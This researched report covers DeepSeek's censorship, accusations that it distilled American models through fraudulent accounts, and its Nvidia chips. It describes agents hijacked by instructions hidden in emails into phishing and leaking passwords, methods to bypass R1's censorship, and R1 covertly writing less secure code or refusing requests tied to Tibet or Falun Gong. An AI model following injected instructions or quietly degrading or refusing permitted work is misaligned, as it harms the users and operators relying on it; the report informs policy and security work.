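DeepSeek's hosted service adds filters to a model that already censors itself. When Fortune (2025) asked about Tiananmen Square, the app began to type an answer about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. A separate filter had removed the model's answer. The service can also filter requests that developers send through its programming interface. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used this interface to test R1 on 646 sensitive topics, almost all in Chinese, and some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

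A copy of the weights on someone else's server has no such filter, but R1's training still affects its answers. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, about 90% of them questions people had posted on Reddit or Twitter. They first removed any prompt that one of three American models flagged as harmful, which avoids the main weakness of Webster's list. In 97% of cases R1 gave a stock statement favorable to China, and in the rest it refused outright. The collection shows that harmless questions can trigger censorship, but it can't show how often this happens because it includes only prompts that R1 censored. V3, R1's base model, censored only about 13% of the same prompts, so most of this behavior probably came from the later training.

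### What the government's own tests found

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the most thorough official tests in September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI's underlying percentages were much lower than 85%. It used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI checked whether a model repeated false or misleading claims,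 while Webster checked for missing reasoning, so a model that refused to answer could score badly on his test and well on CAISI's. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect its results.

CAISI's security results may matter more to an agency than its political ones. An AI agent is a model that can act on a user's behalf, such as by reading and sending email. An attacker can hide instructions in an email for the agent to follow. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. Running the weights on an American server would not remove this weakness.

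In December 2025 CAISI published its November evaluation of another Chinese company's model, in which it called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of party talking points. CAISI used a different and larger set of questions than in September, so this result does not show that DeepSeek had become worse. But China Media Project (2025), using data from the nonprofit SpeechMap, also found that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled version DeepSeek had released up to then. This is some evidence against Webster's guess that the company was making only a minimal effort.

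CAISI has tested a newer model, V4 Pro, but its May 2026 evaluation covers only capability and cost, not censorship. CAISI found V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In September, it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes V4 Pro for comparison but has no censorship results either.

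### Newer models, other languages and other countries

Private groups have tested DeepSeek's more recent models. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed the Chinese government's position. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics built by the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. Aleph Alpha is itself an AI company, and deciding what counts as "balanced" takes more judgment than counting refusals.

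Most of the evidence suggests that English speakers see less censorship than Chinese speakers. Ozerov found that Chinese models favored China more when he asked in Chinese, and generally favored it less when he told them they were working for a company in the United States. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports nearly identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, but it compared them on only about 30 topics and just over 100 prompts.

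When CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, asked DeepSeek about human rights, opposition groups and minorities in countries other than China, it switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about one answer in four. A federal analyst could therefore get a distorted answer on a subject with no obvious link to Beijing.

Naseh and colleagues found a way of prompting R1 that bypassed its censorship in about 98% of cases. Developers can also remove at least some of the censorship from the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that edited R1's weights and reported that it then answered political questions without refusing and kept most of its other abilities. These results may not carry over to every product, so a buyer would have to test the finished one. Ozerov found that altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen sometimes reverted toward the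 original's positions, and *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers struggled to remove state messaging from Chinese models.

### Less secure code for disfavored groups

The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote less secure code when requests included some political details irrelevant to the task. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for programs for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights itself, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused these results.

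CrowdStrike thought the result was more likely an accident of training than sabotage. A model that has learned to react badly to certain words may also do worse work when those words appear in an unrelated request. Either way, the flaws would be just as dangerous to whoever used the program, and a user who tested R1 only with neutral requests would miss the increase in flaws.

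## Was DeepSeek built with copied American models and restricted chips?

The committee's other two findings are that DeepSeek very probably made its models by copying American ones, and that it apparently used restricted Nvidia chips to do so. The case for copying has grown stronger since April 2025, though much of the new evidence concerns models released after R1. The chip finding is weaker than it sounds, because a Chinese company could have lawfully bought about five sixths of the chips on the committee's list.

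### What OpenAI told the committee

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. A developer sends a strong model thousands of questions, saves the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. The written reasoning of a model like o1 is especially useful because it shows the second model how to reach an answer. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it.

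OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. It said they had also used its models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data, and that R1's phrasing resembled that of its own models. The committee said DeepSeek staff had bought "dozens of accounts" under aliases, and that American AI executives had "high confidence" that the copying had happened.

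OpenAI was in a good position to know who had used its service, but not what DeepSeek did with the answers. The resemblance between DeepSeek's phrasing and ChatGPT's is the weakest part of OpenAI's evidence, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT text and any model trained on recent web pages may pick up similar phrasing.

The committee's evidence could not support a claim much stronger than "highly likely". The committee had a letter from one of DeepSeek's competitors and meetings with others, and it did not claim to have seen DeepSeek's training data. It headed this part of its report "Potential Unauthorized Distillation". The Republican press release presented the distillation as fact without adding any evidence.

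### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek's engineers admit in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages they collected to train it contained many answers those models had written. They say they "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown" phase, the last stretch of the base model's training.

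This denial doesn't cover the later training, when another model's reasoning would be most useful to a developer. The engineers describe a different method for that stage. R1-Zero learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, including 26,000 mathematics questions. Human annotators then rewrote some of its reasoning in a more natural style, and a language model rewrote more of it to match. The engineers do not name that language model in the passage. When the journal Nature reviewed the work in 2025, the team told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

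Other researchers have since improved smaller models with the same trial-and-error method, so R1 could have learned to reason without copying. But DeepSeek has not released the data that would show whether it did. Even if DeepSeek did not train R1 on copied reasoning, it could have used OpenAI's models to grade and filter its data, as OpenAI also alleged.

### Is distillation illegal?

The committee called DeepSeek's distillation "unlawful", but the only rule it cited was OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime, though OpenAI can close the account or sue.

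Commentators often overlook this difference. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the practice "illegal in the terms of service". Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic had mentioned only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Copyright law would probably not help OpenAI much, since American law protects only human authorship and OpenAI's terms give customers the rights to the output. Trade-secret law is more promising, because it covers secrets obtained by deception. Fraud and computer-crime laws might also apply to anyone who used false identities or defeated a technical barrier. All of these would depend on how DeepSeek got the answers, since distillation itself is common and companies regularly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

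American AI companies are also being sued over their training data. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* called OpenAI's complaint "ironic" for this reason. The lawsuits make it harder for these companies to argue that training on someone else's material without permission is always theft, though the lawsuits do not excuse fake accounts.

### The accusations of 2026

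On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the committee in a new memo that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

Later that month, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). DeepSeek had the smallest share, a little over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1%. That is tiny compared with the text a base model learns from, but it could matter in later training. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach its small models to reason like R1.

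Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. Some of the requests to Claude were for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek put more work into censorship than Webster had guessed.

Both accusers compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its statement to argue for export controls. But the two companies described similar conduct on separate services, which is better evidence than the committee had in 2025. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign actors of distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

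The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI followed with a joint advisory on September 8, 2026. NSA lists it in its *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, and WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) gives its number as AA26-251A. The agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they said DeepSeek had run organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.

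SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that these campaigns helped train V3 and R1. Most of the American models they list for DeepSeek are too new for that, since GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 all came out after R1's release in January 2025. Only the GPT-4 variants could have helped with the original V3 and R1, so the rest of the list must refer to later versions.

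The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the "true cost" of data from distillation. DeepSeek may have paid little for such data. At $15 per million tokens (fragments of text), the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet models, a billion tokens of answers would cost $15,000. The agencies' objection is stronger if the cost includes what American companies spent to build the models that gave the answers.

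The agencies wrote of Beijing's role only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld pointed out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. China's embassy called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, Lyngaas reported in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

The agencies advised American companies to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. This could make the stolen data less useful, but The Next Web objected that a customer suspected by mistake would have no way to find out.

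It is now very likely that DeepSeek's staff collected answers from American models on a large scale and hid that they were doing it. How much those answers contributed to R1 is still unknown.

### Where the 60,000 chips came from

The committee took its chip estimate from *DeepSeek Debates*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on January 31, 2025. The firm wrote that it believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. High Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021.

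The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The committee wrote "at least 60,000", and its Republican members said in a press release that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". But Patel and colleagues had said that High Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for financial trading and running finished models as well as training.

The committee also described the chips as "currently restricted", which hides when each restriction began.

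| Chip | Estimated number | US licence needed for China since | Could a Chinese company buy it lawfully before then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | August 2022 | Yes |
| H100 | 10,000 | August 2022 | Hardly, as Nvidia had barely begun to ship it |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 | Yes |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 | Yes |

DeepSeek and High Flyer could therefore have bought 50,000 of the 60,000 chips without breaking any US rule. The US did not restrict the H20s, which make up half of the total, until the week the committee published its report. The estimate gives reason to suspect smuggling only for the 10,000 H100s, though it doesn't prove that the companies bought the other chips lawfully.

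DeepSeek may have used even the H100s legally. Patel and colleagues wrote that it had "access" to them, which could mean renting, and US rules did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data center abroad. The committee recommended new controls on remote access for this reason. But Patel and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, so renting may not account for all 10,000.

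The larger of DeepSeek's reported training runs, for V3, used only about a fifth of the H800s in the estimate. DeepSeek has also acknowledged owning A100s, which it used for early experiments with smaller models, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. If these statements are true, DeepSeek did not need any H100s for the training runs it has described. The chip-hours it reported are believable, but outsiders cannot tell from them which chips it used.

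### Designing a chip to fit the rules

The committee also accused Nvidia of undermining the controls by designing chips that only just met them. It wrote that chief executive Jensen Huang ordered a modified chip in response to the 2022 rules, but the Republican press release places the order after the October 2023 rules. Nvidia redesigned its products after both sets of rules.

The 2022 rules applied only to chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips very fast. They did not cover the H800, because Nvidia had slowed its connections but not its calculations. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the rules. Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has more and faster memory, so it is well suited to running trained models.

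Selling a chip that falls below a published limit is legal, even if the seller designed it to fall just below. If officials dislike the result, they can change the limit, as they did in 2023. Smuggling means sending a restricted chip to China without a licence, usually by lying about the buyer. A stricter limit does not stop that, so the government needs investigators and better records of who ends up with the chips. The committee recommended both remedies, but its Republican members described Nvidia's designs as "corporate complicity", which made lawful sales sound like part of a smuggling scheme. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's instructions on what it may sell and where.

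### The smuggling allegations

The committee's most concrete smuggling case came from Singapore, where it said the authorities had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek". But the Reuters headline cited in the report's endnotes describes a fraud charge that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. Singapore's prosecutors accused the men of deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, and the charge did not name DeepSeek as the buyer.

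The committee also pointed to Nvidia's accounts, in which Singapore's share of sales rose steeply after the 2022 controls, although less than 2% of revenue came from chips shipped there. Nvidia said the sales figures reflect where customers are billed, and that the chips go elsewhere, but not to China. The gap between sales and shipments justifies checking where the chips went, but it does not show that any reached DeepSeek.

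Unnamed American officials have made stronger claims. In June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get chips. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 a Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, which are more advanced and which Nvidia may not sell to China. That would probably be a clear violation of export controls, but the official did not explain how the government knew, and the claim is not about V3 or R1.

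### The letters to Nvidia and the Commerce Department

On the day they published the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Huang and gave Nvidia until April 30, 2025 to answer. They asked for its communications with DeepSeek and its contracts with restricted Chinese entities, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*. They also asked Nvidia to name every customer in 11 Asian countries who had bought at least 499 AI chips since 2020, Calcalist reported.

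Moolenaar used Nvidia's records in a January 28, 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" and helped it train much more efficiently. As evidence, he quoted a phrase about an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and the statement that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

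Both phrases appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which DeepSeek had published in December 2024. Nvidia's staff may have copied them from there. The records could contain better evidence of what the engineers did, but these two quotations match DeepSeek's own description of its work.

The letter also weakens the committee's earlier suggestion about banned chips. Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get so much performance from H800s, the chips DeepSeek had always said it used. He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by doing so, and he conceded that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as a "legitimate commercial partner".

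Moolenaar argued that DeepSeek's "true nature" became clear later, when Chinese military institutions began to use its models. But anyone can download the open weights, so military use does not by itself show that DeepSeek works for the military. It does support his broader point that an American supplier cannot know who will eventually benefit from its help.

### What happened to the recommendations

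The committee asked for controls on the H20, which the Trump administration had imposed the day before the report came out. Tech Policy Press reported that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion that quarter as a result. The restriction did not last long. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences for H20 sales, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them.

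In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, the chip people had suspected DeepSeek of smuggling, and more memory. Supporters of the sales, including Huang, argue that if American companies stay out of China, Huawei will take the market and Chinese developers will stop depending on American technology.

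The Commerce Department's H200 rule of January 2026 requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military users. Moolenaar cited the DeepSeek case to argue that sellers cannot know this. He wanted the rule strictly enforced even if that stopped H200 exports. He also asked the department to propose rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. Unlike the federal device bans, such rules could apply to private companies.

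The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act the same month. The bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. In April 2026, a House committee voted to send the full House the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which targets foreign companies that copy American models. These votes advanced the bills but did not make them law.

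The administration can punish distillation without a new law. After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when distillation becomes theft of intellectual property. Companies need a licence to supply certain American goods to foreign organizations on the Entity List. Adding DeepSeek to the list would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not stop Americans from downloading the weights it has already published.
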